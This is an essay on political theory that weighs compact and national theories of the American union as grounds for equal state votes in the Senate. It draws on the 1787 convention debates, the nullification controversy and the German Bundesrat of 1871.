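# Compact and National Theories of Union as Grounds for Giving Founding Units Equal Weight

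## Two accounts of who forms a federal union

The United States Senate is the upper chamber of the American federal legislature. Each of the fifty states elects two senators, and each senator has one vote, so every state has equal weight there regardless of population. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Apportionment Results Delivered to the President* (2021) lists 39,538,223 residents for California, the most populous state, and 576,851 for Wyoming, the least populous, a ratio of about 69 to 1. California therefore has one senator for roughly every 19.8 million people, and Wyoming one for every 288,000. In the lower chamber, the House of Representatives, the federal government distributes 435 seats among the states by population after each census, using a formula set by Congress.

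The Senate has equal-unit representation, which gives each member of a union the same number of seats or votes whatever its population. The House comes close to population-based representation, which gives places seats in proportion to the number of persons who live there. People have defended the Senate's rule on many grounds, including the steadiness that a small chamber with long terms might bring to lawmaking. An older and more ambitious defence appeals to the union's origin. Its defenders hold that independent states made the union by agreement and that an equal vote was among their conditions, a view called compact theory. Their opponents hold national theory, the view that one people made the union and that a people consists of persons.

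### Unions, sovereigns and constitution-makers

A federal order combines self-rule by its members with shared rule over all of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003). In a federation, a constitution divides power between a common government and territorial units such as states, provinces or cantons. Both levels act directly on citizens, and neither can alter the division alone. In a confederation, which is looser, members can typically leave, and central decisions bind member governments but not citizens directly. The American states had such a confederation until the Constitution of 1787 replaced it.

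A founding unit is a political community that took part, as a party, in setting up a union. Many members of federations are not founding units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes unions that came together, when independent states pooled some of their powers (its examples are the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Australia), from unions that held together, when a unitary state such as Belgium or Spain handed powers down to its regions. Even a union that came together can add members later, as the United States did with California and Wyoming, and 50 Shades of Federalism's *Federalism and Federation* points out that a federation may create new units out of its own territory.

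A community is sovereign when it is subject to no higher political authority except by its own consent. The legal scholar Daniel Farber explains in *E Pluribus Unum?* that in the American debates, sovereignty referred to the ultimate source of political authority and had little to do with day-to-day government. None of the main American theories treated Congress or a state government as sovereign. The possible sovereigns were the people of the whole country and the separate peoples of the states.

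A sovereign can also lend out powers and remain sovereign. In *Four Views of the Nature of the Union*, Jud Campbell (2024) gives the example of the British king. Everyone called him "the sovereign", and he held sovereign prerogatives. British and American writers nonetheless agreed that the people had delegated these powers to him and could, in some circumstances, take them back. Much of the American quarrel is about whether the states likewise lent powers to a new government in 1787 or permanently gave up part of their sovereignty.

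Constituent power is the authority to make a constitution. Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues (2021), in *Constituent power and its institutions*, contrast it with constituted powers, such as legislatures and supreme courts, whose existence and authority come from something prior. Loughlin (2024), in *Constituent Power*, describes the underlying conviction that a constitution has authority because its drafters wrote it in the name of "the people", who count as its authors. A unitary state has only one people to name as the author, whereas a federation has several. Eva Marlene Hausteiner, in her contribution to Colón-Ríos and colleagues, argues that a federation's constituent power works through many layers of citizens at once.

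### The two theories

Americans of the founding period mostly shared an account of how legitimate government arises, which Campbell sets out in two steps. First, individuals who are by nature political equals unanimously agree to become a single body politic. That body then adopts a constitution, which requires only a majority. This account works well for one community but gives no guidance on a union of thirteen states, because it does not specify which people made the agreement.

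The compact theory holds that political communities that existed before the union created it by agreement. Each community was bound only by its own consent and keeps the standing it bargained for. The common government holds only the powers the communities delegated to it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in his draft of the Kentucky Resolutions of 1798, a protest against federal overreach, that the Constitution was a compact that merely bore the title of a constitution. Careful compact theorists use "states" to mean the peoples of the states. State governments did not ratify the Constitution, and under this theory they too hold only delegated powers.

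According to the national theory, a single people made up of individual persons forms the union. The member units are parts of that people or instruments it uses, and that people authorises their governments as well as the central one. The theory has two versions, which date the American nation differently. James Wilson, a Pennsylvania delegate to the Continental Congress, thought Americans had become one nation by declaring independence together in 1776. John Marshall, chief justice from 1801 to 1835, accepted that the states had been sovereign until they ratified the Constitution, and he dated the nation from ratification.

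Presidents have endorsed both accounts. The New Republic's *The Idea Of The Nation* recounts that Ronald Reagan stated the compact theory in his inaugural address when he declared that the states had created the federal government. Abraham Lincoln had held that the Union was "older than any of the states" and that it had made them states.

Several founders fit neither camp. James Madison, who did as much as anyone to shape the Constitution, wrote in *James Madison to Nicholas P. Trist* in February 1830 that it "divides the sovereignty", giving one portion to the union over specified subjects and leaving the rest with the states. This report returns to his position because he accepted much of the compact theory's history but rejected several of the conclusions that others drew from it.

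### Three questions inside each theory

Each theory packs together answers to three questions, and a person can answer them separately.

| Question | Compact theory | National theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the union? | Communities that already existed, each consenting for itself | One people, made up of persons |
| Who has a claim to representation in it? | The founding units, equally | Persons, in proportion to their numbers |
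| Who may change its terms? | The parties to the agreement; in the strict version, all of them | A majority of the whole people |

Both sides agree that the people of each state ratified the Constitution separately. In Farber's account, they disagree about how to describe this. Either a single people acted and happened to meet state by state, or distinct communities entered a joint venture that may or may not have later made them one people. Farber compares the argument to medieval disputes about the Trinity, and adds that thousands died in the Civil War while politicians argued about this.

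Constitutions contain amendment rules, which give a more concrete answer to the question of who may change the terms. Madison used the American rule as a test in *Federalist* No. 39, one of the newspaper essays urging ratification. Campbell reports him reasoning that a majority of the people of the Union could amend the Constitution if it were wholly national. If it were wholly federal, by which Madison meant a pact among states, every state would have to agree. The actual rule requires approval by three-quarters of the states, so Madison concluded that the Constitution was partly national and partly federal. The rule has an exception for the Senate, where no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent.

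Who formed a union does not by itself determine how representation should be allocated. It takes further argument to show that states should have equal votes because states made the union, or that persons should because one people made it. The American case is the clearest evidence. A single act of ratification created both a House with seats by population and a Senate with seats by state, so whoever performed that act was evidently able to create either kind of chamber.

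Marshall combined a state-based history of the union with a national conclusion. He wrote that "the several states" had adopted the Constitution, but he also insisted that the United States formed, for most important purposes, a single nation with one people. Campbell finds this puzzling at first sight but explains it by the social contract. Individuals who make such a contract start out separate and become members of one body, and Marshall thought that states, or their peoples, could do the same.

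Madison made a similar point more generally in *Letter from James Madison to Daniel Webster*, written in 1833 to the Massachusetts senator, a leading champion of the national theory. The peoples of the states, he wrote, could have used their authority to set up a mere league, keep the old confederation with larger or smaller powers, or merge into one nation. Instead, they became one people for certain purposes and not for others. He added that while the Constitution remained in force, it would operate in exactly the same way whether its makers had acted as one community or as many. The only difference he allowed would appear if the union dissolved. A union made by separate communities would break up into those communities again, whereas a union made by one people would leave unattached individuals.

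So a compact theorist who wants equal seats needs a further premise, that parties who were equals when they agreed have a claim to remain equals within the union they created. A national theorist who wants seats by population also needs one, because a single people could decide to give each of its regions the same number of seats for convenience, and the theorist has to explain why its members would have a complaint. The argument over the Senate depends on these extra premises at least as much as on who did what in 1787.

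### Nullification and secession

Compact theory has a bad reputation in the United States, largely because of its association with nullification and secession. Nullification is the doctrine that a single state may block a federal law within its borders, and secession is withdrawal from the union. The claim to an equal vote in the Senate differs from both because it is a claim to a share in making common decisions, and it presupposes that those decisions will bind the state once the legislature has made them.

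The nullification crisis grew out of a tariff that Congress passed in 1828. According to an editor's introduction to the *Letter from James Madison to Edward Everett* (1830), the tariff let manufacturers, most of them northern, charge higher prices, which buyers in the South and West paid. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina and other opponents responded that a state could nullify the law. In *Notes on Nullification*, Madison treated an 1828 committee report from the South Carolina House of Representatives as the authoritative statement of the doctrine. Calhoun and his allies argued that the states were parties to a compact and had appointed no common judge over themselves, so each could decide for itself whether the others had broken the terms. Southern leaders later used the same premises to justify secession.

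Madison accepted that the Constitution was a compact among the states but rejected the rest of the nullifiers' theory. In his full letter to Everett, which also circulates as *Mr. Madison to Mr. Everett*, he argued that the compact included a provision for settling disputes about its own meaning, and that a party had no more right to renounce that provision than any other. The nullifiers wanted a state's decision to stand unless three-quarters of the states reversed it. Madison calculated that, with twenty-four states in the union, seven could then impose their reading of the Constitution on the other seventeen, although all were equal parties to the compact.

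Madison distinguished between two kinds of secession that the seceders tended to blur. He told Webster that leaving at will was a breach of solemnly pledged faith, while leaving to escape intolerable oppression was revolution, a right that people have under any government and that needs no special theory of the union. In his December 1832 *Letter to Nicholas Trist*, Madison also cited Jefferson against the nullifiers who revered Jefferson. Jefferson had thought that a compact inherently included a power to coerce delinquent states, whether or not its text mentioned one.

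Madison's combination of views appears again in a 1995 dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas. Farber describes how Thomas traced the Constitution's authority to the people of each individual state, and cites a commentator's observation that Thomas did not go on to advocate nullification. Conversely, a union could let its members leave at will and still weight their votes by population.

The word "compact" is a poor guide to which theory a person held. President Andrew Jackson called the Constitution "our social compact" in *President Jackson's Proclamation Regarding Nullification* of December 1832, in which he condemned South Carolina. In the usage of the time, a social compact was the agreement by which individuals form a society, so a convinced nationalist could believe in one.

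### How a rule arose and whether to keep it

Under the earlier confederation each state had a single vote, and the smaller states wanted to keep that equality in at least one chamber. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Clause*, the Philadelphia convention adopted an equal vote for each state in the Senate on July 16, 1787, by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, and the small states prevailed because their threats to walk out were credible. This history explains why the rule was adopted, but it would do so equally well if the rule were indefensible.

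A justification for a rule has to give people a reason to accept it, which an account of how the rule was adopted may not do. Madison's conduct illustrates the difference. In the convention's bargaining he opposed equal votes for the states, and he lost the July vote. Within a year he was giving the public reasons to accept the rule. In *Federalist* No. 62, he described the equal vote as a constitutional recognition of the sovereignty that remained in the individual states and as a means of preserving it.

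Compact theory makes it harder to separate history from justification, because it treats the history as part of the justification. It claims that an agreement took place and that the agreement still gives the parties a right to what they were promised. Archives can confirm only the first claim. Whether an agreement among eighteenth-century communities should fix the voting weight of people born two centuries later is a moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises it for federations in general: when units differ in size and the small ones get extra weight, why should units matter at all in dividing political power among individuals?

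## The compact argument for equal weight

Laid out in steps, the compact theorist's case for equal votes runs like this:

1. Before the union existed, its founding units were independent political communities.
2. Independent communities are equals, whatever their size.
3. Each of them joined on condition that it would have an equal vote.
4. The agreement still binds the parties.
5. So the union owes each founding unit an equal weight in its decisions.

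Hardly any defender of equal weight needs all of these premises. Delaware has a claim to an equal vote if the other states promised it one and the promise still holds, even if Delaware was never independent. It also has a claim without any promise if independence alone entitles a community to an equal vote. Combining the premises makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a defender can answer an objection to one premise by switching to another.

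The compact argument has three versions. The status version derives an equal vote from the units' sovereignty. The promise version derives it from a promise the other parties made. In the bargain version, the smaller units agreed to join in exchange for an equal vote, and the larger units owe it to them because they got what they bargained for.

Delegates used all three arguments at Philadelphia in June 1787. The compact they had in mind was the Articles of Confederation, in force since 1781, which provided for a single-chamber Congress. Edmund Randolph of Virginia had proposed a two-chamber legislature in which the larger states would have more votes in both chambers. William Paterson of New Jersey answered with a plan that kept each state's equal vote and gave Congress more powers. The small states' delegates were therefore defending a rule they already had. People who defend the Senate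 today appeal to the Constitution, the compact that replaced the Articles, and some of the June arguments do not apply to it.

### Equality from sovereignty

The status version assumes premise 1, which James Wilson and other nationalists denied. It depends mostly on premise 2, for which the delegates could cite the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. In *The Law of Nations, “Preface” and “Preliminaries”* (1758), he reasoned that men are naturally equal in their rights and obligations, that nations consist of men and live together like free persons with no government over them, and that nations are therefore naturally equal too. Strength makes no difference to this equality, since "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant" and a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom. Lee (2023) notes in *Vattel & Bodin* that international lawyers treat the passage as a major statement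 of sovereign equality, the doctrine that states are equal in law whatever their territory, population or wealth.

Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate who later opposed the Constitution, made this argument at the convention. According to Madison's notes in *Records of the Federal Convention*, Martin said on June 19 that separation from Britain had put the thirteen states in a state of nature towards each other. They had entered the Confederation on an equal footing, he said, and had now met to amend it on the same footing. On June 27 he spoke for more than three hours on the same theme, reading aloud from Vattel and John Locke. According to Madison's summary in *Wednesday, June 27*, Martin concluded that equal states cannot confederate with unequal votes without giving up their liberty.

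In *Genuine Information II* (1788), Martin explained to the Maryland legislature why states should vote as equals. He imagined ten people forming a government, one of them ten times as rich as each of the others. If the rich man gets ten votes, he can outvote the other nine together. Even if he treats them kindly, he is still their master. Martin argued that states stand in the same relation to one another as these ten people, so they too should have equal votes. He also cited the Greek cities of the Amphictyonic league, the Dutch provinces and the Swiss cantons, which had all voted as equals.

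The tenth man in the example rules because he holds a majority, ten votes out of nineteen. On Martin's own count, Randolph's plan would have given Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania only 42 votes out of 90, so to dominate they would have needed a lasting alliance and at least one more state. Madison thought the alliance unlikely, since the three lay far apart and depended on different trades (fish in Massachusetts, flour in Pennsylvania, tobacco in Virginia). He and Martin were disagreeing about how safe the small states would be, and a small state's sovereignty does not settle that question.

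Paterson relied less on theory. On June 16, according to the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, an online copy of several delegates' notes, he presented the large states with a dilemma. If no confederacy existed, all the states were equally sovereign, and nobody could bind any of them without its agreement. If the Confederation did exist, Article 5 gave every state one vote, and Article 13 forbade any change without unanimous consent. Either way, the other states could not take away New Jersey's equality. Paterson also asked why, if proportional representation was right, the delegates were themselves voting by state.

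Paterson's dilemma is a good argument for a right to refuse union, but a weaker one for a right to an equal vote after joining. Madison attacked this weakness on June 28, when, according to his *Records of the Federal Convention*, he accused his opponents of confusing two kinds of agreement. A treaty lists certain duties without placing any authority above its parties, whereas the kind of compact under discussion creates such an authority and gives it power to make laws for them. If France, England and Spain signed a commercial treaty with the prince of Monaco and a few other tiny sovereigns, Madison said, the large powers would readily treat the small ones as equals. They would not do so in setting up a council to raise money, levy troops and fix the value of coin, because thirty or forty million people would not put their fortunes in the hands of a few thousand.

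The text of Vattel, Martin's favourite authority, fits Madison's reading better than Martin's. Vattel described an equality in which whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for any other, and no nation may dictate to another. This equality holds among parties with no common ruler, and he drew no conclusion from it about how they should vote if they set one up. Elsewhere in the same work he came close to contradicting Martin outright, because he allowed sovereigns to accept unequal terms. In *Of Nations or Sovereign States*, he counted a state as sovereign even when it had entered an "unequal alliance", in which the stronger ally gets more honour and the weaker gets more help. The terms could vary without limit, provided that the weaker state kept the right to govern itself. He also held that the members of a perpetual confederacy remain sovereign states.

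The historical record does not support the status version, because sovereigns have sometimes accepted unequal votes. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut claimed on June 30 that no confederacy had ever existed without equal votes. Madison replied with the Lycian league, an ancient federation in Asia Minor whose cities had votes in proportion to their importance. The French philosopher Montesquieu had recommended it as the best model of a confederacy. Madison also cited the old German empire, where the king of Prussia had nine votes. He added that even if every confederacy had used equal votes, this would not have helped Ellsworth much, because most of them had fared badly.

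Wilson's objection was less successful. He argued that if communities deserve equal voices whenever a legislature represents them as corporate bodies, then Old Sarum, an English borough with two seats and almost no inhabitants, deserves as many members of Parliament as London. A defender of the status version can answer that the argument bases equal voices on sovereignty rather than incorporation, and that Old Sarum was never sovereign.

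Martin himself made the most damaging concession in his June 27 speech, when he allowed that the states "may give up this right of sovereignty", though he insisted that they had not done so and should not. On that view, a sovereign state can trade away its equal vote. Alexander Hamilton had already reached this conclusion on June 19. He granted that the states met on an equal footing but saw nothing in that to stop them from agreeing to a different system.

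The status version of the argument also applies beyond the Senate, because nothing in its premise singles out one chamber. In *Genuine Information IV*, Martin held that equal sovereigns are due an equal share in making and carrying out every federal law. He complained that the Senate was the Constitution's only federal feature, and that the states had unequal voices in the legislature as a whole and in choosing the executive and the judges. On the status version, he was right to complain. Someone who defends the Senate by appeal to state sovereignty but does not object to the House has already accepted that sovereigns may settle for less than equality.

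### Plighted faith

On June 29 the convention voted, by six states to four with Maryland divided, to drop the equal vote in the first chamber. Ellsworth at once moved to keep it in the second. Most of his speech, as Madison recorded it in *Friday, June 29*, concerned compromise and the small states' need for self-defence. Towards the end he added a different argument, that the states had founded the existing Confederation on an equal vote, and asked whether the convention meant to pay no regard to "this antecedent plighted faith". He repeated the appeal the next day, reminding the delegates that the pact was still in force and that the states had entered it with great solemnity.

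Ellsworth's argument depends only on a promise that is still in force, so it doesn't require a doctrine of sovereignty. The parties owe each other what they promised. If the Articles had given Virginia three votes and Delaware one, the same reasoning would have protected Virginia's three votes.

Madison answered on June 30 that a party demanding that others keep an agreement should at least not have broken it. The Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* for that day show him singling out Connecticut. Under the Articles, Congress raised money by requisitions, which were demands on the states. Madison said that every state had fallen behind on its obligations, but that Connecticut's legislature had recently voted to refuse compliance and had sent Congress a copy of the vote.

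Ellsworth replied that Connecticut had put more troops in the field than Virginia during the war, and that if it had since fallen short, it was from inability. His colleague Roger Sherman added that the states' failures to pay were a reason to give Congress more power, not evidence that Congress was wrongly constituted. The record is uncertain on whether Ellsworth also denied that Connecticut had ever refused a requisition. Robert Yates, a New York delegate who also took notes, has him defying anyone to show that it had, but Madison's version contains no such denial. In his introduction to Madison's *The Journal of the Debates in the Convention Which Framed the Constitution* (1908), the editor Gaillard Hunt quotes Madison calling Yates's notes "Crude and broken". Hunt himself thought them coloured by prejudice but second only to Madison's in importance.

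Even if Madison had his facts right, the breach reply proves less than he needed. It may answer Connecticut, but one state's default does not obviously cancel what the others owe to Delaware or New Jersey. Paterson took this up in notes for a speech he seems never to have given. He wrote that if each violation made the Confederation void, any party could abolish a compact at will by breaking it, and that only the power that made the agreement could rescind it. Hamilton, who opposed the small states' claims, had also said on June 19 that he was not ready to admit that partial breaches could dissolve the Confederacy.

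Even if so many breaches by so many states had released every state from the agreement, the large states would not have gained a right to proportional votes. The other half of Paterson's dilemma would then have applied. Thirteen states would have had no agreement, and none could have bound another without its consent, so Madison's reply could at most have reopened the negotiation.

A better objection is that the Articles promised each state an equal vote only until all the states agreed otherwise. Randolph noted on June 16 that Article 13 provided for amending the whole agreement, so Article 5 was as open to change as the rest. Each state could veto the loss of its equal vote, but the promise gave it no reason to do so if the others offered something better. The promise also concerned a Congress that could not tax anyone, and Madison could fairly doubt whether it extended to a legislature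 with far greater powers. Ellsworth partly conceded this by asking for equality in only one chamber.

The framers bypassed Article 13 by providing that the Constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, although all thirteen eventually did. Martin saw that this cast doubt on the new promise of an equal Senate. In *Genuine Information III*, he reports that the small states' side asked what security the large states could offer. The large states had made a solemn compact before and were now treating it with contempt, so the small states' side asked why they would respect the next one any longer than it suited them.

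Martin meant this as a reason for distrust, but it is also a problem for the promise version. If the equal vote in the Articles was binding, the framers wronged the small states by planning to proceed without unanimous consent, and the Senate's equal vote comes from a document with that wrong in its history. If the promise in the Articles could be set aside once the arrangement had failed and most parties wanted another, the Constitution's promise presumably could be too. The best answer is that every state eventually ratified, Rhode Island last in 1790, so each agreed to exchange the old equality for the new. This makes the Constitution's promise sound between the original parties, but leaves open whether it also binds their successors.

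### The price of joining

Ellsworth warned on June 29 that Massachusetts was the only eastern state that would listen to a plan that denied the states an equal voice in both chambers. The others would risk anything rather than give up "so dear a right". The next day, according to Yates's notes, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states' delegates that he did not trust them and that the small states could find foreign powers to take them by the hand. On July 2 the convention divided five to five on the Senate, with Georgia split, and sent the question to a committee.

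The bargain version uses these events to justify equal weight. The large states wanted a national government that could tax and legislate. They got it because the small states joined, and the small states joined because they were given equal votes in the Senate. A party that keeps what it gained from an exchange should not take back what it gave. This principle is plausible, and it explains better than the promise version does why breaking the deal would be unfair as well as a breach of good faith.

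Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts, who had sat in Congress when it drew up the Articles, told the convention on June 29 that members had long protested against the injustice of an equal vote. He had voted for it himself, but "against his judgment", under the pressure of public danger and the obstinacy of the smaller states. Wilson had made a similar claim on behalf of the larger states. If the larger states accepted equality only because of the war and the smaller states' refusal to yield, their agreement is weak evidence that the terms were fair, and it might not bind them at all.

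The small states' delegates contested the history. Martin cited the journals of Congress, which showed that only Virginia had voted against the equal vote. When the Articles went out for ratification, almost every state proposed amendments, but none, not even Virginia, asked to change that rule. He took this as proof that the states had acted from conviction. Sherman also traced the rule to principle. He said on June 28 that a rich man who enters society gives up more than a poor man, yet both are equally safe with one vote each, and that this reasoning had prevailed when Congress framed the Articles. Paterson observed that the large states had accepted the Articles readily and the small ones slowly, with New Jersey and Maryland last.

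We cannot tell from the journals whether the delegates acted from conviction or necessity, because a reluctant vote looks the same in them as a sincere one. Gerry's account shows that at least one vote was reluctant. Sherman's analogy was also risky for his side, because giving the rich man and the poor man one vote each is the equality his opponents wanted for persons.

A stronger reply did not depend on what anyone had felt. On June 16 Paterson asked whether a donor may "resume his gift" without the recipient's consent. Even if the large states had yielded out of necessity, he said, they were not entitled to take the concession back. People normally hold each other to agreements made under pressure of circumstances, such as a loan taken out in a bad year. The usual excuse for breaking an agreement is a wrongful threat by the other side, and the danger that pressed on Gerry came from Britain,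 not from the small states. The small states exploited that danger, but they were also exposed to it, and Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts argued that the weak needed a union more than the strong did. Gerry's complaint shows that the small states drove a hard bargain, but not that the large states were free to ignore it.

It does, however, remove most of the bargain's moral content, since it explains an equal vote only as what the small states could get. Southern delegates also set conditions, which led to the rule that counted three-fifths of enslaved people towards a state's seats in the House. The union might have failed without this rule, but that did not make it just. Madison argued on June 30 that the deepest division of interests was between states with slavery and states without it, and that if any groups needed special protection in the legislature, it was these two rather than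 the large and small states.

It is also not clear that an equal vote was necessary. Wilson suggested one senator for every 100,000 people, with at least one for each state, and Madison was willing to accept this if the Senate had enough independence. Benjamin Franklin proposed equal votes on appointments and on matters touching state sovereignty, and votes by financial contribution when the Senate spent money. The small states' side held out for more. By July 7, according to the Quill Project's records, Gerry said he would rather agree to the equal vote than have no accommodation, the second time he was prepared to accept a rule he disliked to avoid a worse alternative.

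The two sides disagreed about who was making the concession. The large states thought they were, by accepting equality in the Senate. Martin thought the small states already had a right to equality in both chambers, so the large states were only offering to leave it in one when they needed permission to remove it from either. Deciding who gave up what requires knowing what each side was entitled to beforehand, which leads back to the status version.

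### Sovereigns who agreed to unequal votes

The German Empire of 1871 tests whether sovereignty entails an equal vote. Its constitution opens in the manner of a treaty: the kings of Prussia, Bavaria and Württemberg and the grand dukes of Baden and Hesse "conclude an everlasting Federation". The king of Prussia signed in the name of the North German Federation, which already joined the northern states. According to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *Constitution of the German Empire*, the governments of the member states sent delegates to a Federal Council, the Bundesrat, whose approval every federal law required. The votes there were as follows:

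| Member states | Votes each |
|---|---|
| Prussia | 17 |
| Bavaria | 6 |
| Saxony, Württemberg | 4 |
| Baden, Hesse | 3 |
| Mecklenburg-Schwerin, Brunswick | 2 |
| The other 17 states | 1 |

The Bundesrat's 58 votes were divided among twenty-five states neither equally nor in proportion to population. Prussia had well over half of the Empire's people but 29 per cent of the votes. The founders used other rules where it suited them. In the Bundesrat's standing committees, each state with a seat cast one vote. Bavaria had a permanent seat on the army committee and chaired the foreign affairs committee.

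The German states had as good a claim to sovereignty as New Jersey, and they founded a union by agreement with unequal votes. In a sense they gave up their liberty by doing so, as Martin might have said, because the new Reich could pass laws without each state's consent and commanded their troops. But equal votes would not have prevented that. With one vote in twenty-five, Lippe would still have had to obey laws it had voted against. Any state can be outvoted under majority rule. If sovereignty requires any voting rule inside a union, it requires unanimity, because only a veto would keep a state subject to its own will alone.

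A more serious doubt is whether the smaller states consented freely. Prussia's 17 votes included those that had belonged to Hanover, Electoral Hesse, Holstein, Nassau and Frankfurt, which it had annexed after its war with Austria in 1866. The smaller states could see what had happened to their neighbours, and their consent is more suspect than Gerry's because Prussia both caused their fear and gained from it. Still, Bavaria plainly negotiated. Besides its committee places, it kept control of its own railways and of matters of residence and settlement. The status version claims that sovereigns cannot agree to unequal votes and remain free, so a single willing party to such terms is enough to count against it.

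The promise and bargain versions still apply to the German case, but they no longer favour equality. If the founders' promises bind, the other states owed Prussia its 17 votes and Lippe its one. If Prussia would not have joined for less, then the reasoning that defends the Senate also entitled Prussia to the votes it demanded. Founding gives a unit a say over the terms of entry and then a claim to whatever terms it got, so a compact theorist who wants equal votes has to show that the agreement provides for them.

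The American agreement includes equal shares and the consent clause that protects them. The German founders wrote a very similar safeguard. Fourteen votes in the Bundesrat could block any constitutional amendment. Prussia had enough votes to do this alone, and Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had just enough between them. An amendment also couldn't touch a right that the constitution reserved to a particular state unless that state agreed, but this clause protected Bavaria's privileges rather than an equal share, as the American clause does.

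## The national argument for representation by population

A national theorist can accept everything that compact theorists say about what the founders promised one another and still object to equal votes. The objection is made on behalf of the people who live under the union's laws, and it would apply whoever had founded the union. It runs as follows:

1. The union's laws act directly on persons.
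2. Persons have equal claims to a say in the laws that govern them.
3. A unit has no claims beyond those of its members.
4. When units differ in population, giving them equal votes gives their members unequal votes.
5. So representation should follow population.

The fourth step is arithmetic, but an opponent can dispute any of the first three.

### Laws that act on persons

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress dealt mostly with state governments. According to the Quill Project's records, George Mason of Virginia told the convention on June 6 that Congress represented the states because it acted on them. The new government would act on individuals, he said, so the people ought to choose its representatives.

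In *Saturday, July 14*, Madison records the rule he drew from this, that votes should be proportional wherever the government was to act on the people and equal wherever it was to act on the states as such. He then asked for a single instance in which the new government would not act on individuals. Roger Sherman replied that Congress would sometimes ask the states for quotas of money or troops, but he also wanted Congress to be able to act by itself if a state failed to supply its quota. Luther Martin had rejected the premise on June 27, arguing that the general government existed to preserve the state governments and should not govern individuals.

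The distinction is less sharp than Madison made it sound. When Congress asked Connecticut for money, Connecticut's taxpayers had to find it, so a demand on a state also reached persons in the end. In the same speech, Madison explained why equal votes could be acceptable in the old Congress. It could not compel anyone, so it depended on the states' cooperation, and Pennsylvania's cooperation was worth ten times Delaware's because Pennsylvania was to supply ten times as much money. The Dutch provinces also had equal votes, he said, yet Holland paid about half the bills and governed the whole republic. Once a union can enforce its laws without the states' help, the large states lose this informal weight, and equal votes give the small states equal power in practice. The national argument therefore gives little reason to oppose equal votes in a league whose members can ignore its decisions.

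### Delaware and Pennsylvania

On June 29, according to Madison's notes, Alexander Hamilton took Delaware to have 40,000 people and Pennsylvania 400,000. Here are the two rules applied to his figures:

| | Equal votes | Votes by population |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's votes | 1 | 1 |
| Pennsylvania's votes | 1 | 10 |
| Delawareans per vote | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Pennsylvanians per vote | 400,000 | 40,000 |
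| Delaware's share of the two states' votes | 1/2 | 1/11 |

When each state has an equal vote, one Delawarean counts for as much as ten Pennsylvanians. Apportioning votes by population gives each person the same weight and reduces Delaware's share of the two states' combined votes from one half to one eleventh.

The gap between the largest and smallest states has grown since then. Legomsky (2025), who argues for abolishing state government in *Reimagining the American Union*, notes that Virginia had 12.6 times Delaware's population in 1790 and that California has 69 times Wyoming's today. The nine most populous states now have more than half of the country's people and 18 per cent of Senate seats.

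Martin had claimed that states which gave up equal votes gave up their liberty. Hamilton answered that "it is a contest for power, not for liberty". He accepted that Delaware would lose power, but argued that its people would be no less free than Pennsylvania's if every citizen of either state had an equal vote. Power here means a state's share in decisions that bind other people, whereas freedom belongs to individuals and depends on the terms on which each is governed. The proportional rule would take away Delawareans' advantage over Pennsylvanians, which Hamilton did not consider part of their freedom.

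Hamilton compared Delawareans with Pennsylvanians, but Martin was comparing Delawareans inside the union with Delawareans outside it. Outside the union, Delaware makes all its own laws, and each inhabitant is one of 40,000 people those laws have to suit. In a union of the two states, each would be one of 440,000 on every subject the union controlled. Someone who values living in a self-governing community would lose something, but so would every Pennsylvanian, and an equal vote would not restore Delaware's control of its own laws. Limiting the union to a short list of subjects would protect that control better.

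Hamilton's speech is also weaker support for premise 2 than it first appears. He began by arguing that states could accept unequal votes because every state already denied some people the vote, often for lack of property. He counted inhabitants, many of whom could not vote. On June 30, according to the Quill Project, Madison described a plan he had considered but not proposed. One chamber would represent the states by their free inhabitants only, and the other by all inhabitants, counting enslaved people as if they were free. The second chamber would have given slaveholding states extra seats for people who had no say in who filled them. In *Populists have always hated the Senate. How does it survive?*, Feldman (2026) finds both self-interest and principle in Madison's support for representation by population, since Madison came from the largest state and was a lifelong slave owner. Modern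 readers understand the argument to require an equal vote for each adult citizen, which is more than most of the delegates who used it were willing to grant.

### "Imaginary beings"

James Wilson stated the third premise on June 30, when he answered Ellsworth's motion for an equal vote in the second chamber. He estimated that the seven smallest states contained 24/90 of the American people and, under the motion, could control the six states that contained the other 66/90. He then asked of the government the delegates were forming, "Is it for men, or for the imaginary beings called States?"

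He was reversing a question that William Samuel Johnson of Connecticut had asked the day before. In Robert Yates's notes, which the Quill Project prints beside Madison's, Johnson asked whether the government was for the people of America or for the political societies called states, and answered, "Undoubtedly for the latter." In Madison's milder version, Johnson said that the government was for both.

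Wilson's claim was about whose good a government should serve. He accepted that states existed, and later in his speech he called them necessary and valuable parts of a good system. Madison, in *Monday, June 25*, reports Wilson's fuller account, in which each American is a citizen of both a state and the union. The state governments serve people as citizens of their states and the general government serves them as citizens of the union, so individuals should be represented in the general government. Legomsky's modern version of the argument is that interests belong to people, not states.

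Benjamin Franklin had already applied this premise to state boundaries. In Teaching American History's *Monday, June 11*, he reasons that a state's interest consists of its members' interests, so a state is not injured unless its members are. He was therefore willing to give parts of Pennsylvania to New Jersey and Delaware to make the states more equal in size, as long as nobody was worse off. This would alarm people who think a state has claims of its own.

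Madison approached the same conclusion from another direction. He complained on June 29 that delegates laid too much stress on the states' rank as political societies. Political bodies form a scale, he said, with minor corporations that can do very little at the bottom and fully sovereign empires at the top. Even under the Articles, a state's laws stood to the Confederation's roughly as by-laws stand to the law of a state, and the new Constitution would leave the states with less power still. Yates's notes add a question about Maryland, whose counties voted as units: did this make the counties sovereign? (Madison later accused Yates of badly misreporting this speech, though both versions contain the scale.)

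If being a political society entitled a body to an equal vote, a county or a guild of mechanics would be entitled to one too. Anyone who wants to stop at states has to explain why the entitlement starts there. That may be possible, because differences of degree can be large, and a state with its own courts and criminal law has far more power than a guild. Madison also faces a difficulty. His scale ranks bodies by their powers, and Delaware had the same legal powers as Pennsylvania, so the two states rank equally. To conclude that Pennsylvania deserves more votes, he has to compare their populations, and that requires premise 3.

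### States with interests of their own

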